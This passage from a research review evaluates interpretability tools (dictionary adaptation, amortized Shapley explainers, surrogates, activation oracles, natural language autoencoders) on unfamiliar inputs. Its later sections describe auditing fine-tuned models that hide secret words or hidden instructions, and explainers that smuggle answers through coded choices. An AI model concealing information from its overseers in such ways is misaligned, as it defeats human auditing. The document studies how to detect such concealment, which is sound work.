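Lim and colleagues' own method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes only the directions of the features. It leaves the dictionary's encoder unchanged. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature responds to an activation, so a text activates the same features just as strongly as before. GAE has two steps and needs about 2,000 unlabeled activations from the new text.

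The first step rotates the dictionary. Let *W* be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, *U*<sub>dec</sub> the dictionary's *r* strongest directions, and *U*<sub>new</sub> the *r* directions in which the new activations are largest. The rotated dictionary is

*W′* = *U*<sub>new</sub> *T* *U*<sub>dec</sub>ᵀ *W*.

Multiplying each feature by *U*<sub>dec</sub>ᵀ gives its *r* coordinates along the dictionary's strongest directions and discards the rest. *T* rotates (or reflects) those coordinates, and *U*<sub>new</sub> maps the result into the new subspace. Any *T* would align the subspaces, so the method picks the one that keeps the features closest to their original directions.

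The second step refits the features to the new activations. For activations *h<sub>i</sub>* with feature strengths *z<sub>i</sub>*, it finds the directions *W* and offset *b* that minimize

(1/*N*) Σ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *Wz<sub>i</sub>* − *b*‖² + λ₁‖(*I* − Π)*W*‖² + λ₂‖*W* − *W′*‖²,

where *N* is the number of activations and Π projects onto the new subspace. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes directions outside the new subspace, and the third penalizes moving away from the rotated dictionary. Because the strengths are fixed, this is a regression problem with an exact solution, and no gradual training is needed.

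Both steps together took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Fine-tuning took about 2 minutes for GPT-2 and 12 minutes for Pythia. Each of the other three methods took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and 4 hours for Pythia, and used 100 million tokens.

| Comprehensiveness of the transcoder | GPT-2, web | GPT-2, filings | GPT-2, HaluEval | Pythia, web | Pythia, filings | Pythia, HaluEval |
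|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.984 | 1.117 | 0.579 | 1.249 | 0.860 | 1.502 |
| Retrained | 1.118 | 1.034 | 0.528 | 1.315 | 0.821 | 1.393 |
| SAEBoost | 1.476 | 1.542 | 0.921 | 1.296 | 1.297 | 1.530 |
| FaithfulSAE | 1.186 | 1.134 | 0.740 | 1.056 | 0.822 | 1.171 |
| GAE | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

GAE scored highest in all six transcoder tests and in five of the six SAE tests. Retraining the dictionary was sometimes worse than leaving it frozen. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, retraining lowered comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.528 and increased the change in cross-entropy from 0.047 to 0.276. SAEBoost did well with transcoders, but for the GPT-2 SAE it scored slightly below the frozen dictionary on web pages and filings.

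Lim and colleagues also tried a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval. GAE took about 30 seconds, compared with almost five and a half hours for fine-tuning, but the gains were small. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794 and AOPC from 0.572 to 0.597.

Much of the improvement may be a general gain rather than a repair of losses on new text, because GAE also raised the transcoders' comprehensiveness on their own training corpora, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia. Its gains on new text were larger, but for GPT-2 the smallest of these was on HaluEval, the only text on which the frozen transcoder's performance had clearly dropped.

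Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because Lim and colleagues used one random seed and report no error bars for these comparisons. They also chose GAE's settings separately for each kind of text, using comprehensiveness and cross-entropy on held-out prompts. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, the method did not become steadily more accurate with more data. The change in cross-entropy was 0.0014 with 2,048 activations, 0.0121 with 4,096 and 0.0018 with 8,192.

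### Why rotation alone can fail

The most informative experiment applied GAE's two steps separately to the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval. The geometric gap here uses 32 directions, so it can be at most 8.

| Version | Geometric gap | Comprehensiveness | Change in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not stated |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
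| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

The gap was probably not the main reason for the transcoder's low score. Rotation alone closed the gap but lowered the score. Refitting alone improved both other measures, even though most of the gap remained.

Rotation probably did harm because it forced all the feature directions into 32 of the activation's 768 dimensions, while the encoder still produced strengths suited to the old directions. In four of the six SAE tests, Lim and colleagues selected settings that used rotation alone, and these beat the frozen dictionary. Those rotations kept more dimensions, 512 of 768 for GPT-2 and 1,024 of 2,048 for Pythia. This fits the explanation, although the type of dictionary also changed.

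Two older methods for aligning datasets by their geometry also had mixed results on HaluEval. Subspace alignment raised the GPT-2 transcoder's comprehensiveness from 0.737 to 0.895, but cut the Pythia transcoder's from 1.021 to 0.544. CORAL, which matches how coordinates vary together, lowered the GPT-2 score to 0.409 and raised the Pythia score to 1.305.

Even successful adaptation can change how a feature affects the model's output. Under GAE, the same texts still activate the feature, but its new direction can push the output toward different words. Lim and colleagues checked this for three features each related to nationalities, first names and professions, which they chose using only the frozen dictionary. On new HaluEval prompts, a feature's direct effect on the relevant words kept its sign in 93% to 96% of cases. In the other 4% to 7%, a description of the effect written before the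 adaptation would have been backwards.

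## Experiments on learned attribution and surrogate models with new inputs

Amortized explainers and surrogate models learn from past runs of a model, so either can be wrong about inputs unlike those it learned from. Several studies have tested surrogates on such inputs, but few have tested amortized explainers directly.

### How a network learns to predict Shapley values

Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "great" and "wonderful" a score of 4. It gives 3 if only "great" is present, 2 if only "wonderful" is present, and 0 if neither is. Removing "great" from the full review lowers the score by 2, and removing "wonderful" lowers it by 1. These effects add up to 3 instead of 4 because the words are partly redundant.

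Shapley values fix the total by averaging over the orders in which the words could arrive. "Great" adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 2.5. "Wonderful" adds 2 or 1, so its value is 1.5, and the two values add up to 4. With *d* features, the value of feature *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/*d*) Σ<sub>S</sub> [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|),

where *S* runs over all sets of features that don't include *i*, *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are present, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*. Computing all the values for 20 features takes over a million runs.

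Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to output all the values in one pass, without computing any true Shapley values for it to copy. Their loss is

*L*(θ) = E[(*v*(*S*) − *v*(∅) − Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*; θ))²],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over training inputs *x*, classes and random sets *S*, with very small and very large sets more likely. The scores of the features in *S* should add up to the amount by which *S* raises the output. In the example, the only sets to consider are the two single words, so the loss averages (3 − φ₁)² and (2 − φ₂)². If the scores must add up to 4, the minimum is at 2.5 and 1.5, the Shapley values.

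FastSHAP makes its scores add up to the model's output by dividing any gap equally among the features. If the network predicts 2.2 and 1.4 when the output is 4, the correction adds 0.2 to each, giving 2.4 and 1.6. This brings the scores closer to the true values, but it also removes a mismatch that could have warned of a bad explanation. On an unfamiliar review, the final scores might be 0.5 and 3.5, which are wrong but still add up to 4.

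On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy. But the test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases, and the theoretical guarantee of exact values holds only for inputs from the training distribution. By default, FastSHAP also relies on a second trained network, which estimates *v*(*S*) as the classifier's average output given the visible features. That average depends on which features tend to occur together in the training data, so a change in which features co-occur could make the second network inaccurate too.

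Stochastic amortization is a simpler approach. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, computed a cheap, noisy estimate of the scores for each training input and fitted a network to these estimates by ordinary regression. Let *L̃* be the network's mean squared error against the noisy estimates, *N* the variance of the noise, and *B* the mean squared bias of the estimates. The network's error *L* against the correct scores then satisfies

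(√(*L̃* − *N*) − √*B*)² ≤ *L* ≤ (√(*L̃* − *N*) + √*B*)².

If *L̃* is 10, *N* is 9 and there is no bias, the true error is 1. If the squared bias is 4 instead, the true error could be anywhere from 1 to 9. Systematic errors, unlike random ones, don't cancel out over many training inputs.

The experiments fit this prediction. On photographs divided into 196 patches, the network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples per image, even though its training estimates used about a tenth as many. A substantially biased estimator gave poor results. But every quantity in the bound is an average over the training distribution, and Covert and colleagues tested the network on unseen examples from the same datasets. Their results therefore show that it can handle new examples of the kind it was trained on, but not how it performs on other kinds.

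### One coefficient per attention head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did test a learned attribution method on new tasks. Their method, AT2, uses the attention heads of a language model, the components that control how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Simply averaging the attention from all heads gives good attributions for some models and very poor ones for others. AT2 instead learns one coefficient for each head. The score of part *i* of the text is

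τ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> θ<sub>ℓh</sub> · *A*<sub>ℓh</sub>(*i*),

where *A*<sub>ℓh</sub>(*i*) is the attention that head *h* in layer *ℓ* gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θ<sub>ℓh</sub> is the learned coefficient.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and made 32 random ablations of each, hiding each token with probability one half. For every ablation, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original response. They then trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of that response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half as long as one run.

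The main test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). For a new text, the evaluator makes random ablations, ranks them by the actual probability of the response and by AT2's summed scores, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match. Suppose the response has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under three ablations, whose summed scores are 5, 2 and 3. The rankings disagree about the order of the last two, so the LDS is 0.5.

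Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained one version of AT2 on each test task and another on a generic dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the generic dataset was Dolly 15k, a collection of instructions, and the test tasks were news summaries and three kinds of question answering. They also tested which of a reasoning model's written thoughts had influenced its final answer. There, the generic dataset was AGIEval, a set of law, logic and mathematics problems, and the test tasks were reading comprehension and opinion questions about world affairs. The generic and task-specific versions had similar LDS results, and both did about as well as fitting a new surrogate to each text, which takes at least 32 runs.

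The shift from Dolly 15k to the test tasks is mild, because the part of Dolly that the researchers used also consists of summarization, information extraction and question answering. Going from logic problems to opinion questions is a bigger shift, but the coefficients still transferred. One likely reason is that AT2 learns only a fixed weight for each attention head, while the model computes its attention afresh for every input.

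The LDS would miss some errors because it depends only on rankings. If every score were ten times too large on a new task, the LDS would stay the same, although the scores would no longer predict the size of an ablation's effect. AT2 also can't represent interactions between tokens. And when "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, the model may attend to evidence for both, so AT2 can give a high score to text that supported the word the model didn't write.

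### Direct tests of explainers that read the input themselves

AT2 starts from the model's own attention, but most amortized explainers are separate networks that must learn from examples which input features matter. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) trained one to explain a sentiment classifier for Yelp restaurant reviews, then applied both the classifier and the explainer to SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. They compared the explainer's ranking of the words with a ranking from Shapley values calculated by a slow and fairly stable sampling method. The correlation was 0.61 on Yelp and about 0.50 on SST-2.

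Yang and colleagues present this as a success because KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached only 0.46 on SST-2 and took over 90 times as long. On Yelp, KernelSHAP reached only 0.24 even with 200 samples, so SST-2 seems to be easier to explain, probably because its texts are shorter. The frozen explainer still did worse on SST-2, so the shift may well have lowered its score by more than 0.11. Training a second explainer on SST-2 would show how much of that loss was avoidable.

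A second experiment tests whether the explanations are useful in a new domain. Yang and colleagues took a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another and used it to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. A separate classifier, called a calibrator, used the explanation scores to correct the model's answers. Accuracy was 68.0% with the amortized explainer's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP's and 67.3% when every word had the same score. The researchers conclude that the amortized scores generalize to new data, but the differences are so small that the test can hardly distinguish good explanations from none at all. The paper advises against explaining out-of-domain predictions without checking the explanations.

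Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate the error of a model's predictions on images and tables in *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*. To score a feature, their method hides it and records how much the estimated error rises. They trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones, trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another, and changed the correlations and variances in artificial data. They report that their scores stayed more faithful than those of existing methods, including CXPlain, an amortized explainer that they say fails under complex shifts. The error estimator trains together with the model and changes the model's weights, so the method can't explain a model that is already trained.

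There is little direct evidence on how well amortized explainers work on new inputs. The papers that introduced FastSHAP and stochastic amortization don't test for input shift, and AT2 is the only one of these methods tested on large language models. Someone who applies such an explainer to new material has to ablate some of the new inputs to check whether the scores are still accurate, or rely on a method such as Selective Explanations, which estimates the quality of individual explanations.

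### Surrogates outside the data they were fitted to

Surrogates have been tested under shift for longer. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simple example of how one can fail. Suppose two features *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal in the data, and a model outputs "yes" whenever *x*₂ is at least 0. A surrogate that outputs "yes" whenever *x*₁ is at least 0 matches the model every time, although it uses the wrong feature. If the features become independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the surrogate matches the model only half the time.

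The researchers compared several methods on records of defendants, school students and patients. They fitted each explanation on data from one place, such as a US state, and tested it on data from another. The model being explained was a five-layer neural network, and fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same answer as the model. LIME and SHAP, a related method based on Shapley values, explain single predictions, so the researchers combined several of their local explanations and applied the nearest one to each new case. MUSE produces a set of if-then rules for the whole model. The last two rows show ROPE, the researchers' own method.

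| Explanation | Defendants | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear formula | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

The older methods lost between 12% and 23% of their fidelity, and ROPE lost at most about 7%. ROPE's single formula lost almost nothing because it matched the model poorly from the start, so its small loss doesn't make it a good explanation. Among defendants, it ended up level with MUSE. The ROPE version with several rule sets was better than the older methods both before and after the shift.

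ROPE looks for the surrogate with the smallest worst-case disagreement:

*Ê* = argmin<sub>E</sub> E<sub>x</sub>[max<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> ℓ(*E*(*x* + δ), *B*(*x* + δ))].

*B* is the model, *E* is the surrogate, ℓ measures their disagreement, and Δ is a set of small changes to the input. For each training input, the method looks for the change δ at which the two disagree most, then adjusts the surrogate to reduce that disagreement. In the two-feature example, it could make *x*₂ negative and leave *x*₁ positive. This would flip the model's answer but not the surrogate's, showing that the surrogate relies on the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and colleagues also prove that if the worst-case disagreement averages at most ε, then the effects of changing a single feature by an allowed amount on the surrogate and the model differ by at most 2ε on average.

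They also tested different kinds of shift on artificial data. When the correlations between features changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity, LIME and SHAP lost nearly as much, and ROPE lost less than 10%. When the means or variances changed, LIME and SHAP lost much less, and their losses were closer to ROPE's than to MUSE's. The labels in these datasets were random, so the network could learn only noise. The methods may rank the same way on real models, but the losses may differ in size.

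### What a fidelity score depends on

Lakkaraju and colleagues counted matching answers. For models that output numbers, fidelity is often a ratio, and then it can fall without any increase in disagreement. This matters for the drop from about 0.65 to 0.289 among the lowest-income homes in Eshbaugh's house-price experiment. The score there is

λ = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the network and *g* the surrogate. Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to strongly nonlinear behavior of the network in low-income areas. But λ also falls if the network's predictions vary less there. With the same squared disagreement and half the variance, a score of 0.65 would drop to 0.30, almost exactly the reported value. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

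The surrogate's error in predicting actual prices was slightly lower among the lowest-income tenth (0.676) than in the data it was fitted to (0.718). Among the highest-income tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network it was imitating, with an error of 0.841 compared with 0.927.

A fidelity score can also mislead when neither the data nor the model has changed. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* fits local surrogates to a small neural network at 50 points where the network is almost undecided between two classes. Each surrogate learns from 3,000 random variations of its point. The paper then measures skill,

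TMS = 1 − *D*(*g*, *f*) / *D*(*r*, *f*),

where *D* is the mean squared difference between two sets of predictions and *r* is a reference that always predicts the same probability. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference.

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Mean squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
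| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All samples | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The overall skill of 0.742 mostly reflects points far from the one the surrogate is supposed to explain. Close to that point, where a local explanation matters most, skill is only 0.258.

### Ablated inputs are unlike real ones

Explainers such as FastSHAP and AT2 get their training targets from ablations, and they are usually tested with ablations too. If the model's output changes because an ablated input is unusual, that change affects both the explainer and its score.

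*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* measures how unrealistic artificial inputs can be. It adds random noise to five numerical features from US census records, including age and capital gains. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Both values are zero for most people, and the noise then has an even chance of making each one negative, so at least one becomes negative 75% of the time. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Drawing samples from similar real records avoided the problem entirely.

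The paper also tested LIME's own sampling on six census features, four of them categories such as occupation. Only 0.2% of these samples were impossible, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of them, compared with 10% of real records held out from its training. Surrogates fitted to LIME's samples had a mean squared disagreement with the model of 0.017 on real records, compared with 0.006 for surrogates fitted to resampled records. The top feature differed between the two kinds of surrogate in 90% of cases. LIME's samples were also more spread out than the resampled records, so the unrealistic combinations may not be the only cause of these differences.

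Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, tried to make ablations realistic for signals such as heartbeats. Replacing part of a heartbeat with a flat line would create an input unlike the model's training data, so they used a generator to fill the gap with a plausible alternative. The ablation method strongly affects how faithful an explanation appears. On one artificial dataset, GRAIL's explanations scored 0.872 for faithfulness when the evaluators used the generator to replace parts of the signal, and −0.184 with a cruder method. On real heartbeats, the scores were 0.828 and 0.374.

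Running the generator many times for each signal is slow, so the researchers also trained a network with the FastSHAP loss to predict the scores about 1,000 times faster. The network learned from a different method of removal and was faithful to that method. On real data it was also competitive with the slow version when they removed parts with the generator, but on artificial data with a weak signal it was less faithful. Checking the total of its scores doesn't reveal this problem, because the method forces them to add up correctly.

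An amortized explainer thus learns a particular definition of "removed" during training. Thiagarajan and colleagues make the same point about CXPlain, which needs retraining if the user wants to replace removed features with their average instead of zero. Testing an explainer with the same removal method used in training can't show whether that definition was sensible.

### Explanations that contain the answer

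Another way to deal with unrealistic ablations is to train a new predictor on incomplete inputs. Some amortized explainers do this with two networks. A selector picks a few features, and a predictor predicts the answer from those features alone. Joint training rewards correct answers and usually penalizes selecting many features. High accuracy is supposed to show that the selected features were the important ones.

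An earlier paper, *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), showed that the selector can encode the answer in its choice of features. The researchers trained one such method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and allowed it to select one pixel out of 784. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time. The selector had classified the digit itself and picked a pixel whose position stood for the answer, for example one corner for a 3 and another for a 7, so the predictor only had to learn which position stood for which digit. The researchers also proved that a selector with a penalty on extra features never needs more than one feature if there are at least as many features as classes and the input determines the answer.

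The usual tests don't handle this well. Giving the selected pixels to the original classifier brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. Training a new classifier on the selected pixels lets it learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore built EVAL-X, a classifier that learns from random selections. During training it sees each feature with a probability of one half, regardless of what the image shows, so the choice of pixels carries no information about the digit. It maximizes

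E[log *q*(*y* | *m*(*x*, *r*))],

where *y* is the correct answer, *r* is the random selection, *m*(*x*, *r*) is the image with the other pixels hidden, and *q* is the probability that EVAL-X assigns to the answer. The researchers also trained an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor learns in the same way and so has no opportunity to learn a code.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
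|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. Part of that drop could come from EVAL-X itself, because its training images show a random half of the 784 pixels and almost never have just one visible. But no single pixel contains enough information to tell ten digits apart 96% of the time, so the conclusion about L2X still holds.

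Selectors trained jointly with their predictors can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. In synthetic data where one variable determined which of two formulas produced the answer, REAL-X always selected that variable. The other methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, because the predictor could infer the right formula from the other selected features.

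On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X ranked best, with an average of 1.08, and L2X ranked worst, with 3.57. L2X's own predictor was still 75.0% accurate, close to the 78.0% of a model that saw the whole image, so its accuracy did not reveal that the selections were poor. EVAL-X was only 54.0% accurate on the same selections, which did reveal it. But EVAL-X is also a trained network, and it predicts the diagnosis from the visible features based on its own training data. On images from another hospital, a low score could mean either that the explanations had failed or that EVAL-X needed retraining.

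## Experiments on language models trained to describe activations

FastSHAP and AT2 only estimate how much each part of an input mattered, whereas users can ask an activation oracle any question. No training set can cover every possible question, so almost every practical use of an oracle depends on generalization.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues start with two copies of one language model. The first copy, the target, processes a text, and the researchers save some of its activations. The second copy, the oracle, receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each saved activation. After the oracle's second layer, each saved activation *v* is added to the oracle's own activation *h* at the matching question mark:

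*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If *h* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 10), then *h′* is (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). A *v* of (0, 20) would give the same result, because only its direction matters. The oracle's remaining layers then process the prompt as usual and produce an answer. Training adjusts a small set of extra weights in the oracle to make the correct answer more likely.

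| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | Facts about the target's instructions, such as the tone they ask for |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on seven datasets covering truth, sentiment, verb tense and so on |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the saved activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text.

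### Tests on unfamiliar material

Karvonen and colleagues first tested the oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, which covered the language of a text, the topics of headlines, whether a sentence's subject was singular, and whether a historical figure was male. The oracles did clearly better than untrained copies of the same models, which scored near chance. The shift from the training data was fairly mild, since the questions were still yes-or-no and one training dataset was also about gender.

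The auditing tasks are much further from the training data, because the target is now a fine-tuned model and the answer appears nowhere in the text it processes. The table includes the secret-word result from the start of the report for comparison.

| Task | Target model | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a secret word | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 4%, best earlier interpretability method |
| State a hidden instruction | Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 52%, best earlier interpretability method |
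| Help an AI agent work out what a model was fine-tuned on | Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, an earlier method that compares activations |
| Recall facts about invented people | Three open models | about 14% | about 5%, untrained copies |

On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle recalled 35% of the facts about invented people. Such percentages are hard to judge because the information may be only weakly present in the activations. The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that ignores activations did better than the oracles.

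Training on a more varied mix of tasks helped. The researchers compared training on instruction questions alone, on those plus classification, and on both plus context prediction. The full mix scored best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test. It also contained more examples, so they ran a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples in each mix. Adding context prediction still improved most scores, even though it left room for fewer question-and-answer examples. Training on the full million examples gave the best results overall, so variety and quantity both seem to matter.

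Results also depend heavily on which activations the oracle receives. One oracle trained only on instruction questions named the secret word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when given a single well-chosen activation. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B scored 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three quarters of the way through. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret has no easy way to find out which activations to use.

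### Why wrong answers are hard to spot

A probe predicts one fixed property, so a modest set of labeled examples can show whether it still works. An oracle takes many kinds of questions and would need such a set for each. Its answers are fluent even when the activation doesn't contain the information, and the question suggests what a plausible answer would be.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested oracles they had trained themselves. When asked about a target model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names. Rewording the questions changed these oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction.

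In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked an oracle to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, including ones where the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

Even a correct answer may not reflect the target's internal state. The oracle may have recovered the nearby text from the activation and answered from that, which researchers call text inversion, or it may have used facts from its own training.

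Accuracy can also understate how well an oracle distinguishes cases. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, but ranking the cases by the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

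### Controls that tell reading from guessing

The simplest control gives a language model the text without the activations, like the text-only baseline for probes. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to LIT, the method from which activation oracles developed, using the kind of questions earlier papers had asked, such as which currency a country has. With Llama-3.1-8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, while with Ministral-8B, LIT scored 0.61 and the text-only model 0.68.

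Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method matched LIT on most of the six question sets, so a good score on these benchmarks can't show that a tool detects anything beyond the input text.

To test whether the oracle was answering from its own knowledge, they fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted the names, such as a person with a Spanish-sounding name coming from Spain. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the details among the people, and to zero when they made up the details too. Karvonen and colleagues used shuffled details in their own test, so stereotypes about names can't explain their 14%.

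Li and colleagues also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the describing model instead of the target. A faithful description should then contain none of them, but LIT's answers still matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Another control keeps the tokens the same but changes the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning about both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification for both versions on 53 of the 54 phrases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time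 when the problem was complete.

Another experiment removed the activations. The oracle gave informative answers when asked what a Qwen model was concealing about politically censored topics in China. But an ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well, and on some prompts the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. The oracle's training seems to have loosened its own censorship, so its answers are weak evidence about the target model.

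Some results were positive. When the researchers slightly steered a model's activations toward pirate speech, the oracle detected the change before it appeared in the text. The oracle also had some success at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, which fell to about 5% after the researchers excluded answers that a model could infer from the preceding text.

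Some of these tests may have supplied too few activations. In a similar test on Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when given the full text.

### Better training and confidence estimates

Bauer and colleagues suspected that many of the original training questions had answers that were hard to find in the activations, so training on them would reward guessing. They replaced these questions with a task in which another language model splits the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle has to answer from the activations of the first. This change, together with activations from five layers and a few smaller adjustments, raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244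 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The answers became more specific, but the researchers say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

They also trained a model on the same tasks using the text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the oracle, but they consider this early run too uncertain to be strong evidence.

Training hasn't eliminated invented answers, so users need a way to tell which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compared ways to do this on four oracles that named a secret word correctly 17% to 65% of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless, and Qwen3.6-27B's average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Asking the same question twenty times and measuring how often the answers agreed worked much better. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each one directly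 worked better still.

On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases. Filtering by agreement can't catch errors the oracle makes consistently, such as answering 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need questions. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation *h* into a description *z*, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training the two together minimizes

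E[‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²],

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions still contained many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were also more reliable. These checks cover only claims about the input, because there is no record of what the model was "thinking" to check the other claims against.

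Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction is the wrong test of faithfulness, because a false description can still identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer mentions a particular king whenever a text is about Korean court records. The reconstructor can learn that the king's name stands for such texts, much as L2X's predictor learned which pixel position stood for which digit.

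Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. But a paraphrase would keep the king's name, so this test can't rule out Šekrst and Geld's problem. Deleting claims one at a time is a more relevant test. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

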